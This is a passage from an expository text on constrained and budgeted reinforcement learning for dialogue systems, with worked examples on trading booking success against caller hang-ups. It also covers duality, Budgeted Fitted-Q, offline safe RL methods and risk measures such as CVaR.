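Ramirez and colleagues compared constraints with penalties outside dialogue. They trained a classifier that had to assign an average probability of at least 70% to one class, and tried 20 penalty weights spread over six orders of magnitude. None hit the 70% target. Fourteen left the average near 50%, and six pushed it to 75% or more. They then used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for the update rule, and 15 of them hit the target. Accuracy at the target was 84%, compared with 74% for the penalty that came closest to it. They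 concede that a finer search might well have found a suitable weight, so the experiment shows that weights are awkward to tune in this task but doesn't settle whether a suitable one exists.

A constraint also makes people more accountable for loosening a safety standard. Raising the limit on hang-ups from 2% to 4% is a visible decision that someone has to defend, whereas lowering a penalty weight looks like routine tuning, even if it doubles the number of people who hang up.

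Ramirez and colleagues still recommend penalties for preferences that have no natural threshold. The small penalty per turn is a good example, since nobody can say that eight turns are acceptable and nine are not. If a company knows what a hang-up costs it and would accept any number of hang-ups for gains that outweigh that cost, the cost belongs in the reward. A limit would only rule out trade-offs the company wants.

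### Is a constraint only a penalty with an automatic weight?

At each step of the update rule, the policy just maximises a penalised reward, so a safety constraint can seem to be only a penalty. This objection relies on the *reward hypothesis*, which says that any goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Bowling, Martin and colleagues, credits the idea to Sutton. If the hypothesis is true, a separate cost signal may be convenient but is not necessary.

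A theorem supports the objection. The highest value that any policy gives the Lagrangian depends on $\lambda$. In the keypad example with a 2.2% limit, it is $0.956 - 0.022\lambda$ up to the switch at $\lambda = 2.41$ and $0.85 + 0.022\lambda$ after it. This V-shaped curve never falls below the success rate of the constrained optimum, and the distance between that rate and the bottom of the V is the *duality gap*. Here the bottom is 0.903, which is also the success rate of the half-keypad policy, so the gap is zero.

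Paternain and colleagues proved that the gap is zero for constrained reinforcement learning in general, provided that rewards are bounded and some policy satisfies the limits with room to spare, as speech does here. Duality often fails when, as in this case, return and cost are not convex functions of the policy. The proof instead uses how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. Return and cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies, and any weighted average of two policies' frequencies can be achieved by a third policy. The best achievable return is therefore a concave function of the limit. Paternain and colleagues conclude that penalty weights and limits give the same set of best trade-offs, but add that stating the limit is often much simpler.

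The objection is largely right about the *value* of the optimum, but weaker on how to obtain a policy that achieves it. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a patrol problem. An agent moves between a base and two regions. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and should otherwise stay at the base as much as it can. Flipping a fair coin at every step to choose between the two available moves solves the problem. But with a fixed weight on each region, the agent either neglects both regions, if the weights are low, or stays in one forever, if that region's weight is high. If both weights are exactly 1, every policy earns the same penalised reward, including those that violate the constraints. The optimal policy is always among those that maximise the penalised reward at the best $\lambda$,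 but in cases like this it is one of infinitely many.

Their remedy is to make $\lambda$ an input to the policy and keep updating it after training. The weight then records how far the system has fallen behind on each requirement. They prove that the long-run average meets every limit and that the return falls short of the optimum by at most an amount proportional to the step size. In a simulation with four regions, all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements. For the keypad, this method produces the alternation described earlier, with $\lambda$ moving between 2.20 and 2.42 for as long as the service runs.

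A defender of the objection could reply that this is still a penalty, only one that changes. That is fair, but people don't usually have a changing penalty in mind when they discuss the reward hypothesis. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) shows that a *stationary* reward, one that gives the same number for the same state and action at all times, cannot express a class of problems that includes constrained MDPs. The dispute is then partly about words, because a designer who keeps adjusting the penalty to hold a stated limit has adopted the constraint, even if they call it a penalty. But training once with a fixed penalty does not solve the constrained problem in general.

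The theorem also assumes that the policy can be any function from states to probabilities, which may not hold in practical systems. For a neural network policy, Paternain and colleagues bound the gap by an amount proportional to the network's approximation error. They tested this on a grid where an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding an unsafe bridge with 99% probability. With a fine-grained policy and exact optimisation at each step, the gap vanished. It grew as they made the policy coarser, and with a very coarse policy the agent never learned to reach the goal. Requiring the policy to be deterministic has a similar effect. The best deterministic policy for the keypad under the 2.2% limit succeeds on 85% of calls, while the bottom of the V stays at 90.3%, a gap of 5.3 points.

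The zero-gap theorem also assumes fixed transition probabilities, even if the system has to learn them, and this condition matters more for an unknown user. The designer may need the limit to hold for every user within some range of possible behaviour. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which this uncertainty about transitions opens a gap, which closes when the range shrinks to a single model. A designer who wants a guarantee for users the system has not encountered therefore can't count on weights and limits being equivalent.

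### What a limit on the average still allows

If the company sets the limit at 5% instead of 2.2%, the constraint has no effect, because sending everyone to the keypad produces only 4.4% hang-ups. Half of the impatient callers still hang up. Even under the 2.2% limit, 25% of impatient callers hang up, compared with 1% of patient callers. When only 2% of callers are impatient, as in one case in the table above, the same limit permits the keypad on 74% of calls, and 37% of the impatient callers hang up. The rarer these callers are, the larger the share of them that can hang up before the average exceeds the limit. Protecting them requires a separate limit for each kind of user, or a measure of the worst cases.

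In an ordinary MDP, one policy can be best from every starting state, but *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows that under a constraint the best policy can depend on how often dialogues start in each state. Suppose that half of all calls go smoothly and never reach the choice between speech and keypad. If the 2.2% limit on hang-ups applies to all calls together, the system can send every caller in the difficult half to the keypad, because the smooth calls lower the average and a 4.4% hang-up rate in half the calls is 2.2% of the total.

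An expected cost is also a poor guide to any single dialogue, in which the caller either hangs up or doesn't. Even over 100 calls with an average hang-up probability of 2.2%, there is an 11% chance of no hang-ups and a 7% chance of five or more. A limit of zero is the exception, because costs can't be negative and an expected cost of zero therefore means the bad event never happens, if the estimate is correct. For an irreversible action such as a payment, it may be simpler to remove the action from the states where it could do harm, as NJFun's designers did with obviously bad choices.

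The limit also does not hold while the system is still learning. In the keypad example, the first eleven batches of callers all got the keypad and hung up at twice the permitted rate, because $\lambda$ started at zero. Starting it at 3 would have put the early callers on speech, but fewer of their calls would have succeeded. A policy that learns gradually also reacts late. In the patrol problem, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues found that a standard method, which changes the policy and the weight together in small steps, needed about 8,000 more rounds to change its behaviour after the weight passed the switching point, and it broke the limit by more in the meantime. Training against a simulator moves these violations away from real people, but Ramirez and colleagues warn that a model can satisfy a constraint on its training data and break it on new cases.

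The half-keypad policy also decides by coin flip, so two people with the same request can get different treatment for no reason that anyone could give them. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* raises this problem for websites that roll a die for each customer, and notes that recording the random numbers would make the decisions reproducible but no easier to explain or answer for. The coin flip can be defended as a fair lottery, since every caller has the same chance of getting the keypad, but the stakes are unequal because an impatient caller who loses the draw is 25 times as likely to hang up as a patient one.

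How hang-ups are spread across callers also depends on whether the system tosses the coin once per call or once per person. Suppose everyone calls four times, even after hanging up. If the system tosses the coin for each call, 68% of impatient callers hang up at least once. If it assigns each person permanently to speech or keypad, 47% do, but those assigned to the keypad face a 50% risk on every call. Both schemes average 2.2% hang-ups, so the constraint gives no reason to prefer either.

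## How can one policy be trained for any chosen level of risk?

A company may want to take fewer risks with a first-time caller than with a regular one. Carrara argues for a cautious start because a newcomer who hangs up may never call again, and a call that ends early provides little data about that person. A regular caller has a history that shows what they tolerate, and one bad call is less likely to drive them away. The company might accept hang-ups on 2% of first calls and 6% of later ones.

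In a constrained MDP, the risk limit is part of the training problem and the finished policy takes only the dialogue state as input, so changing the limit requires a new training run. The designers could train one policy per limit and switch between them, which is sensible if two limits are enough. This would take many training runs if the limit should move gradually as the system gets to know someone, or if managers want to compare many settings before choosing one.

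In a *budgeted MDP* (BMDP), the policy takes the budget β as an input, so the same policy can serve any limit within a range. Boutilier and Lu introduced the idea in 2016, with an algorithm that needed a finite list of states and known transition probabilities. Spoken dialogue has neither, because confidence scores are continuous and nobody knows in advance how callers will behave. Carrara and colleagues extended the method to continuous states and unknown users.

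### The budget joins the state and the action

In this version, the state becomes a pair $(s, \beta)$, the dialogue so far and the remaining budget. The action also becomes a pair, $(a, \beta_a)$, so the policy chooses both what to do now and how much budget to leave for the next turn. If the caller's reply leads to state $s'$, the next decision starts from $(s', \beta_a)$.

Suppose that each keypad request makes 25% of callers hang up, that spoken questions never do, and that there is no discounting. The policy starts with a budget of 0.5 and requests the keypad, which uses 0.25. The other 0.25 is for the 75% of callers who stay, so the next budget can be 0.25/0.75, or one third. After a second keypad request, the same calculation leaves one ninth. A third request would again use 0.25, which is more than one ninth, so the policy can make it only with probability 4/9. Over many calls, exactly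 50% of callers then hang up. A spoken question uses none of the budget.

Planning like this requires two Q-functions, $Q_r$ for reward and $Q_c$ for cost. Both depend on the next budget, because a larger budget allows riskier and more rewarding behaviour later. The aim is the same as in a constrained MDP, except that if two policies have equal reward, the one with the lower cost is preferred.

In an ordinary MDP, the greedy choice is simply the action with the highest Q-value. Here it is a small constrained problem, which the policy solves afresh at every turn. It looks for a probability distribution $\rho$ over pairs $(a, \beta_a)$ that solves

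$$\max_{\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{\rho}\bigl[Q_r(s,a,\beta_a)\bigr] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\rho}\bigl[Q_c(s,a,\beta_a)\bigr] \le \beta .$$

The Bellman equation keeps its usual form, except that this greedy distribution replaces the maximum and the equation updates reward and cost together.

### Choosing from the upper edge

Each pair of action and next budget is a point on a graph with expected cost on the horizontal axis and expected reward on the vertical axis. Suppose that a completed booking earns 2 points and that the policy has these four options, with invented rewards:

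| Option | Action now | Next budget | Expected cost | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | speech | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | keypad | 0 | 0.25 | 0.8 |
| C | speech | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| D | keypad | 1/3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The budget is 0.4. Option C drops out because B costs less and earns more. The other three points form the upper edge of the *convex hull*, the smallest convex shape that contains all the points. The budget lies between the costs of B and D, so the policy mixes those two. It takes D, the riskier one, with probability

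$$p = \frac{0.4 - 0.25}{0.5 - 0.25} = 0.6$$

and B otherwise. The expected cost is 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.4, exactly the budget, and the expected reward is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.86. Without the coin toss, the best affordable option is B, which earns 0.8. Mixing A with D would also meet the budget but would earn only 0.82.

The same three points give the answer for every other budget:

| Budget | Choice | Expected reward |
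|---|---|---|
| 0 | always A | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | A 60%, B 40% | 0.62 |
| 0.25 | always B | 0.80 |
| 0.4 | B 40%, D 60% | 0.86 |
| 0.5 or more | always D | 0.90 |

The first 0.25 of budget adds 0.3 to the reward, and the next 0.25 adds only 0.1. Carrara and colleagues prove that the upper edge always rises and flattens out like this, so it is enough to look at two neighbouring corners. An option can also be excluded even when no other single option is better on both reward and cost. For example, an option with cost 0.4 and reward 0.85 would have a higher reward than B and a lower cost than D, but mixing B and D gives a reward of 0.86 at the same cost.

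### Budgeted Fitted-Q

The policy still has to learn $Q_r$ and $Q_c$ from recorded dialogues. *Budgeted Fitted-Q* does this by extending the fitted-Q method. Each record now holds the state, the action, the budget handed on, the reward, the cost and the next state. The algorithm starts with both Q-functions at zero and repeats three steps:

1. For each record, take the next state and the budget handed to it, compute all the cost and reward points there, and find the greedy mixture on the upper edge.
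2. Add the mixture's expected reward to the recorded reward and its expected cost to the recorded cost. These sums are the two targets for the record. (With discounting, multiply the mixture's values by γ first.)
3. Fit a neural network that predicts both targets from the state, the action and the budget handed on.

Suppose four records each contain a keypad request that handed on a budget of 0.4. Three callers stayed and reached the state with options A to D, so each of their records has a target cost of 0.4 and a target reward of 0.86. The fourth caller hung up, which ended the call with a cost of 1 and a reward of 0. The average cost is (3 × 0.4 + 1)/4 = 0.55, and the average reward is 0.645. A policy with a budget of 0.5 therefore can't make this request and hand on 0.4 every time, but it could hand on a smaller budget after the same request.

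The network takes the next budget as an input but not the current one, because an action's consequences depend only on the next budget. The policy uses the current budget when it chooses an action. The next budget is a single number alongside the many that describe the dialogue, so Carrara and colleagues give it its own layer to ensure that it has enough influence on the network's output.

Most of the computing goes into finding the upper edges. In the dialogue experiment below, the sample calls include seven different actions and the algorithm considers 101 budgets from 0 to 1, so each record has at least 707 points. The algorithm processes 5,000 records in every round. Records within a round don't depend on one another, so several processors can handle them in parallel.

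### Why exploration has to cover cautious behaviour too

Ordinary ε-greedy exploration ignores cost, so it records plenty of high-reward, risky behaviour and little cautious behaviour. A policy trained on these records therefore has poor estimates for small budgets.

Carrara and colleagues demonstrate this in a maze with two corridors, one with high rewards and high costs and the other with low rewards and no costs. Each corridor's most rewarding cell is at the far end, so the agent has to go all the way in to find it. The agent gets nine moves, and random noise disturbs each one. With ordinary exploration, it collected its data along the risky corridor and ignored the safe one. The budgeted policy trained on this data performed badly when its budget was low.

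Their alternative, *risk-sensitive exploration*, draws a random starting budget between 0 and 1 for every episode. At each step the agent either follows its current budgeted policy or picks a random action and next budget, with the average next budget no higher than the current one. After each of ten batches, Budgeted Fitted-Q retrains the policy on everything collected so far. With this method, the agent explored both corridors, and the trained policy did well across the whole range of budgets. As the budget grew, the agent took the risky corridor increasingly often instead of the safe one.

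A dialogue system that explores only for reward may have the same gap in its data. It would record many calls that use the keypad but few that complete the form by speech, and it needs data on those speech calls to serve a new user with a budget near zero.

Risk-sensitive exploration belongs in a simulator because it can be risky for real users. Half of its episodes start with a budget above 0.5, which in the keypad example means that the policy may lose more than half of those callers. The condition on random steps also restricts only the budget handed on, not the cost of the action itself, so even at a budget of zero, a random step can be a keypad request, which has a 25% chance of a hang-up.

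### One policy against ten

The dialogue test is a harder version of the keypad problem, run entirely on simulated callers. The system must fill three slots within ten turns, and it earns a reward only if all three values are right. It can ask for any slot by speech or by keypad, or read back a summary for the caller to accept or deny. Speech recognition gets 60% of answers wrong, so the chance of recognizing three spoken answers correctly on the first try is 6.4%. Each keypad request has a 25% risk that the caller hangs up.

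The confidence scores give little help in telling correct answers from errors, because the simulator draws the scores for each from heavily overlapping distributions. The settings that Carrara and colleagues list imply that an answer scoring above 0.5 is correct only about 57% of the time.

A single budgeted policy achieved almost the same trade-off between reward and hang-ups as ten policies, each trained with its own fixed penalty weight λ. The comparison was repeated six times and tested on 1,000 dialogues. The single policy's results varied less between repetitions, and it kept to every budget it was given.

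A slight loss in performance is acceptable for a policy whose risk level anyone can change without retraining. The effort saved is probably less than tenfold, since each round of Budgeted Fitted-Q takes more computing than a round of ordinary Fitted-Q. The method also still needs tuning. Most settings of the neural network made little difference, but in the dialogue task the strength of *regularisation*, a penalty that keeps the network from fitting noise, was decisive.

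### Two calls that fail

Carrara and colleagues print two failed calls handled by the same policy, one at a budget of 0 and one at 0.5. The slots are only numbered in the original, so the names area, price and food are added here for readability.

At a budget of 0, the policy never uses the keypad. It asks for the price twice, the area once and the food six times, then reads back its summary on the tenth turn, when the call runs out of time. The researchers attribute the repetition to the low confidence score for food. That fits four of the five repeats, but at the other one food had the highest score of the three, and the new answer scored only 0.14. The last two repeats were unnecessary, because the system already had the right food. However, it had the wrong area, because it misheard the answer the only time it asked. That answer scored 0.62, so the system never checked it, and the summary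 would have been wrong even if the call had not run out of time.

At a budget of 0.5, the policy also begins with spoken questions and asks four. It then asks for the price by keypad, which corrects an error, and reads back a summary. The caller rejects it because the area is wrong. The policy next asks for the food by keypad, although the system already has it right, and the caller rejects a second summary. Finally, the policy asks for the area by keypad and the caller hangs up. The policy checks the area last because the misheard answer scored 0.68, higher than either of the other spoken answers.

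Both calls earn no reward, but only the hang-up counts as a cost. A budget of zero therefore protects a newcomer from hang-ups but not from the other kind of bad call. That protection also relies on the simulator's assumption that nobody hangs up at a spoken question. A real caller might well hang up before hearing the same question a sixth time, and then a policy that always avoids the keypad would be the riskier one. To prevent this, the designers would have to measure how often people hang up after repeated questions and count those hang-ups too.

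Three keypad requests lead to a hang-up 58% of the time. This is above the budget of 0.5 but does not violate it, because the budget limits the average over all calls, and calls in which speech works need fewer requests or none.

### How reliable is the budget?

Value iteration for an ordinary MDP converges because its Bellman operator is a *contraction* when γ is below 1. If two guesses at the Q-function differ by at most $d$, they differ by at most $\gamma d$ after one update, so repeated updates bring all guesses to the same answer. Carrara and colleagues prove that the budgeted operator is not a contraction whenever there are at least two actions.

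In a numerical version of their counterexample, the first guess is that a cautious option costs 0 and earns 0, while a rewarding one costs 0.01 and earns 1. With a budget of 0.01, the policy takes the rewarding option, for an expected reward of 1. If a second guess puts both costs 0.01 higher, the rewarding option exceeds the budget, so the policy takes the cautious one and the expected reward falls to 0. A difference of 0.01 between the guesses therefore changes the expected reward by 1, which is 100 times as much. Replacing 0.01 with a smaller number throughout makes this factor as large as one likes.

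Nothing therefore guarantees that the iteration converges or that it has only one possible end point, although it did settle in all the experiments. The paper conjectures an explanation, which Carrara turns into a theorem in his thesis. The operator is a contraction if reward never changes too steeply with cost: a difference in cost between two options may bring a difference in reward at most $L$ times as large, where

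$$L < \frac{1}{\gamma} - 1 .$$

For the driving task described below, with γ = 0.9, the condition requires a slope under 0.11. It can't hold for the dialogue task, because γ was 1, which makes the right-hand side zero. Options A to D above would need a γ below one third, and the system would then give almost no weight to anything beyond the next turn or two.

A limit on the length of calls makes this less worrying. In the dialogue task, the state includes the turn number and no call exceeds ten turns. An exact calculation would get the last turn right in the first round, the turn before it in the second, and so on, finishing after ten rounds whether or not the operator is a contraction. The experiment used eleven rounds, but a neural network is never exact, and the counterexample also shows that a tiny error in estimated cost can reverse a decision near the edge of the budget.

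Errors in the estimated cost did matter in the driving task. A simulated car earned reward for speed, and its cost was the share of time it spent in the oncoming lane while overtaking. With a budget of 0, it still spent about 10% of the time there. Carrara and colleagues suggest this happened because the algorithm uses the one next state in each record, where the theory calls for an average over all possible next states, and because the network only approximates the Q-functions. Since the budget limits the estimated cost and the actual cost can be higher, a company would have to measure the hang-up rate at each budget it planned to use.

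Carrara also points out that the policy must choose the next budget before it knows how the caller will reply, so every possible next state gets the same budget. Suppose a spoken answer is clear half the time and doubtful half the time. A keypad request has a cost of 0.25, and it adds 5 points to the success rate after a clear answer and 30 after a doubtful one. With an overall budget of 0.125, the policy has to assign 0.125 to both cases, so it uses the keypad half the time in each, for an average gain of 8.75 points. If it could save the whole budget for doubtful answers, it would gain 15 points with the same number of hang-ups. Boutilier and Lu's original method allows this, but it can only solve small, fully known problems.

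The test's biggest gap for unknown users is that every simulated caller had the same 25% hang-up probability, in training and in testing. If a caller instead had a 50% chance of hanging up at each keypad request, the policy from the first example, which makes two requests and sometimes a third under a budget of 0.5, would lose this caller 81% of the time. Under a budget of 0.1, the policy makes a single request in 40% of calls, so this caller would hang up 20% of the time, again well above the limit. Only a budget of zero would still hold for a less patient caller, and only if speech requests really don't cause hang-ups. The policy also can't work out which budget suits the caller, so someone has to set it. When Carrara later tested cautious first dialogues with callers of varying patience, he used handwritten policies, not budgeted ones.

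### Later policies with an adjustable limit

Since 2023, several groups have built policies that take a risk limit as input, mostly for simulated robots and cars. The studies below are not about dialogue, but most train the policy on a fixed set of recordings, as a company might do with its call logs.

*Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trains a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next action from the recent history, the reward still to be earned and the cost still to be incurred. An operator can change the risk level by entering a different cost. In tests, the actual cost stayed close to the requested cost and below it. A simpler imitation policy that also took the cost limit as input worked when the limit was within the range of costs in its training data. When the limit was higher than any cost in that data,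 the policy's actual cost rose sharply in one task and its reward fell in others.

Strict limits can also be hard to meet. *SaFormer* (2023), a similar method, met 11 of 12 limits in one set of tests. It missed the strictest limit on the smallest data set, which had 202 recorded runs, while the others had more than 1,000.

Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain why such requests can fail. These networks learn what the recorded system did when it achieved a given reward at a given cost. If $\alpha$ is the smallest share of recordings that match the request, the gap between the request and what the policy delivers has an upper bound proportional to $1/\alpha + 2$. That factor is 12 when one recording in ten matches and 1,002 when one in a thousand does. For a newcomer, a company would request high reward at very low cost,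 but its logs may contain few such calls. Bai and colleagues respond by giving more weight to recordings with a good balance of reward and cost, and by adding a cost penalty that adjusts itself during training.

*Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) estimates values for limits not used in training, but needs more computation than ordinary penalty methods. *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), or CAPS, trains several policies in advance and switches between them to suit the limit. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Real-Time Budget Constraints* (2023) applies the limit to each run, not just to the average. That would suit costs that build up during a call, such as repeated questions, which could be limited to two. It cannot set an adjustable risk of hang-ups, because a call can have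 only one and any limit below one forbids it.

Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, return to how the budget should change from step to step. Subtracting each cost as it occurs works if the outcome of every action is certain, but otherwise bad luck can lead to a state where no action fits the remaining budget. Suppose the budget is 0.15 and the next state is equally likely to have an unavoidable future cost of 0.2 or 0. Subtraction leaves 0.15 in both cases, which is too little if the cost is 0.2. Their rule first computes the slack, which is the budget minus the lowest achievable expected cost, here 0.15 − 0.1 = 0.05. It then sets the next budget to the slack plus the unavoidable cost of the state that actually occurs. The next budget is therefore 0.25 if that cost is 0.2 and 0.05 if it is 0, which averages to the original 0.15. They prove that any policy that keeps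 to actions within this changing budget also stays within the overall limit, provided the cost estimates are right.

Under this rule, the next budget depends on the next state, which Budgeted Fitted-Q doesn't allow. But it depends only on how much cost is unavoidable there, not on how useful a risk would be, so the rule would not save the keypad for doubtful answers in the earlier example. It also excludes any action that doesn't fit the budget on its own. With a 25% hang-up risk at each request and a budget of 0.5, it would allow only two keypad requests, and 44% of callers would hang up. With a budget of 0.1, it would never use the keypad, whereas Budgeted Fitted-Q would request it 40% of the time. Chance would no longer decide which callers on a small budget are asked to use the keypad, but fewer of their calls might succeed.

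Brahmanage and Kumar compared their method with four others on 38 standard tasks. The table shows their method alongside the Constrained Decision Transformer and CAPS. An average cost above 1 exceeds the limit.

| Method | 21 robot tasks (Safety Gym) | 8 robot tasks (Bullet Gym) | 9 driving tasks (MetaDrive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained Decision Transformer | cost 1.06, reward 0.54 | cost 1.04, reward 0.68 | cost 0.80, reward 0.42 |
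| CAPS | cost 0.76, reward 0.36 | cost 0.86, reward 0.57 | cost 0.54, reward 0.38 |
| Brahmanage and Kumar's method | cost 0.57, reward 0.38 | cost 0.67, reward 0.58 | cost 0.81, reward 0.69 |

CAPS and the new method stayed within the limit in all three groups, and the new method earned far more reward in the driving tasks. The Constrained Decision Transformer earned the most reward in the robot tasks but went slightly over the limit. These results are averages, and individual runs varied widely. In one robot task, the new method had a mean cost of 0.79 with a standard deviation of 2.10, so some runs were far above the limit.

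In all these methods, a person chooses the limit. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026) automates part of that choice. The system detects or predicts a change in its surroundings, then converts the rest of an overall safety budget into a threshold for the next decision. A dialogue system could in principle treat a new caller as such a change. According to the paper, however, the safety properties hold only under certain conditions, one of which is that the constraints are correct for the situation the system has detected. A dialogue system would therefore have to judge correctly how patient a new caller is before it had seen that caller lose patience.

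## Which measures of risk protect the users that an average leaves out?

A 5% limit on the average hang-up rate still allows half of the impatient callers to hang up. The limit could instead apply to a statistic that gives more weight to bad outcomes. Carrara and colleagues point out that maximising expected return gives no control over the spread of results, and that most decision-makers would accept a somewhat lower average to improve the worst results. How well such a statistic protects a minority depends partly on whether it ranks dialogues or people.

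### Variance, value at risk, CVaR and the worst case

In the formulas below, $Z$ is a loss, such as 1 for a hang-up and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ is the share of cases that count as the tail, here 5%.

A *variance penalty* subtracts the spread of the return from its average:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[G] - \kappa\,\mathrm{Var}_\pi(G), \qquad \kappa \ge 0 .$$

A variance penalty ignores direction, so unusually good results count against a policy as much as unusually bad ones. In the keypad example, if each success counts as 1 and each failure as 0, the variance is 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.128 for speech and 0.956 × 0.044 = 0.042 for the keypad, so the penalty backfires and makes the keypad look even better. A policy that failed every caller would have zero variance and receive no penalty.

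*Value at risk* (VaR) is the loss that all but the worst 5% of cases stay within:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min\{z : P(Z \le z) \ge 1-\alpha\}.$$

VaR does not measure how bad outcomes get beyond its cutoff. With the keypad, 95.6% of dialogues end without a hang-up, so the VaR is 0. It would jump to 1 as soon as the hang-up rate passed 5%.

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average loss within the worst 5%. If many cases tie at the threshold, only enough of them count to fill the 5%. The standard formula takes care of this by searching for the best threshold $\eta$:

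$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min_{\eta}\Bigl\{\eta + \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(0,\,Z-\eta)\bigr]\Bigr\}.$$

For hang-ups at the keypad, the best threshold is 0, which gives a CVaR of 0.044/0.05 = 0.88. The worst 5% of dialogues are the 4.4% that end in a hang-up and another 0.6% that don't. CVaR excludes everything outside the tail and averages within it, so the average can hide a very badly served 1% among a mildly affected 4%.

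*Worst-case* or *robust* optimisation chooses the policy that does best with the least favourable user $u$ in some set $U$:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{u \in U}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi,u}[G].$$

It ignores how common each kind of user is, and it offers no protection to anyone the designers left out of $U$.

### Bad dialogues and badly served people

The next table applies these measures to hang-ups when everyone gets the keypad. For users, the loss is each person's probability of hanging up. The last column describes a different population, in which every caller has the same 4.4% chance of hanging up.

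| Measure | Over dialogues, either population | Over users, 5% impatient | Over users, all alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.044 | 0.044 | 0.044 |
| Variance | 0.042 | 0.011 | 0 |
| VaR (5%) | 0 | 0.02 | 0.044 |
| CVaR (5%) | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.044 |
| Worst case | 1 | 0.50 | 0.044 |

Every measure over dialogues gives the same result for both populations, so none can show that a minority bears most of the harm. When the loss is a yes-or-no event rarer than $\alpha$, CVaR over dialogues is the average divided by $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.05$, limiting CVaR to 5% is the same as limiting the average hang-up rate to 0.25%. That limit would protect impatient callers, but only because the policy would almost never use the keypad.

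CVaR over users distinguishes the populations. VaR over users ranks them in the wrong order because its cutoff falls just short of the impatient 5%, so its value is the 2% rate of the patient callers.

Measuring risk over users requires several calls from each person or some other way to group them. If everyone calls only once, the two populations produce identical logs. Treating each caller's single result as their hang-up rate would give a CVaR of 0.88, because that calculation ranks dialogues again.

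Suppose the company knows that impatient callers exist and wants hang-ups to stay below 5% for every type of user. Impatient callers hang up at half of keypad requests, so the system can use the keypad on at most 10% of calls while it does not know the caller's type. At that limit, overall success is 0.85 + 0.106 × 0.1 = 86.1%. Compared with giving everyone the keypad, success rises from 50% to 81.5% for impatient callers and falls from 98% to 86.3% for patient callers.

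A 5% limit on CVaR over users gives the same policy here as the limit for every type, because the impatient callers are exactly the worst-off 5%. If only 1% of callers were impatient, the worst-off 5% would also include patient callers. The CVaR limit would then allow the keypad on 43% of calls, and 22% of impatient callers would hang up. The limit for every type would still allow the keypad on only 10% of calls. That share would fall to 5% if the designers added a type of caller who always hangs up at the keypad, even if no such person ever called.

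### Working out what kind of caller this is

The system could do better by treating the caller's type as a hidden variable and updating its belief from their behaviour. Let $b$ be the probability that a newcomer is impatient, which starts at 5%. After a keypad request that doesn't end in a hang-up, Bayes' rule gives

$$b' = \frac{0.05 \times 0.50}{0.05 \times 0.50 + 0.95 \times 0.98} = 2.6\% .$$

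After a hang-up, the belief rises to 0.025/0.044 = 57%. After a spoken question, it stays at 5%, because in this example nobody hangs up in response to speech. The system can therefore learn about a caller's patience only by taking the action that may drive the caller away.

A *partially observable MDP* (POMDP) weighs this trade-off by planning over beliefs. Its Bellman equation adds up the immediate reward and the value of acting on whatever the system learns:

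$$V(b) = \max_a \Bigl\{ R(b,a) + \gamma \sum_{o} P(o \mid b,a)\, V(b_{a,o}) \Bigr\},$$

where $o$ is what the system observes and $b_{a,o}$ is the updated belief.

Suppose that one hang-up cancels out three successes and there is no discounting. For a single call by a newcomer, the keypad scores 0.956 − 3 × 0.044 = 0.824, less than the 0.85 for speech. If the newcomer will call twice, trying the keypad first still scores 0.007 less than using speech both times. Over three calls, it scores 0.034 more, because the system can keep using the keypad with people who tolerate it and return to speech with those who hang up.

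This calculation assumes that people call again after hanging up. If they never do, the same trial loses 0.068 over three calls, and the system should keep using speech.

A *Bayes-adaptive* model does the same when the unknown is a set of probabilities rather than one of two types. It might describe each caller's hang-up probability with a beta distribution, which behaves like a count of earlier events. If the prior has a mean of 4.4% and counts as much as ten past requests, one hang-up raises the estimate to (0.44 + 1)/(10 + 1) = 13%. The two-type model puts the same caller's risk at 29%. Both models start from the same average, so the difference comes entirely from the designers' assumptions about how callers vary.

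POMDPs and Bayes-adaptive models normally maximise expected return, so on their own they still let likely gains for patient callers outweigh harm to impatient ones. One remedy is to apply the 5% limit to CVaR over the current belief. The system could then use the keypad on 10% of a newcomer's calls, 18% after one keypad call without a hang-up, and 33% after two. Completing two keypad calls would take about fifteen calls on average, so caution also slows learning. An impatient caller who happened to complete both would then face a 17% risk on each call. A strict limit for every type would never relax this way, because a call without a hang-up makes impatience less likely but never rules it out.

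### Chance and ignorance

Some of the uncertainty about a call would remain even if the system knew the caller perfectly. The variance of hang-ups splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Z) = \mathbb{E}_u\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(Z \mid u)\bigr] + \mathrm{Var}_u\bigl(\mathbb{E}[Z \mid u]\bigr).$$

At the keypad, 0.031 of the total of 0.042 comes from chance in what each caller does, which is called *aleatoric* uncertainty. The other 0.011 comes from differences between callers and is *epistemic*, meaning that it arises because the system doesn't know which kind of caller it has. Getting to know a caller reduces only the epistemic part, about a quarter of the total here. Even a caller known to be patient will still hang up at one keypad request in fifty.

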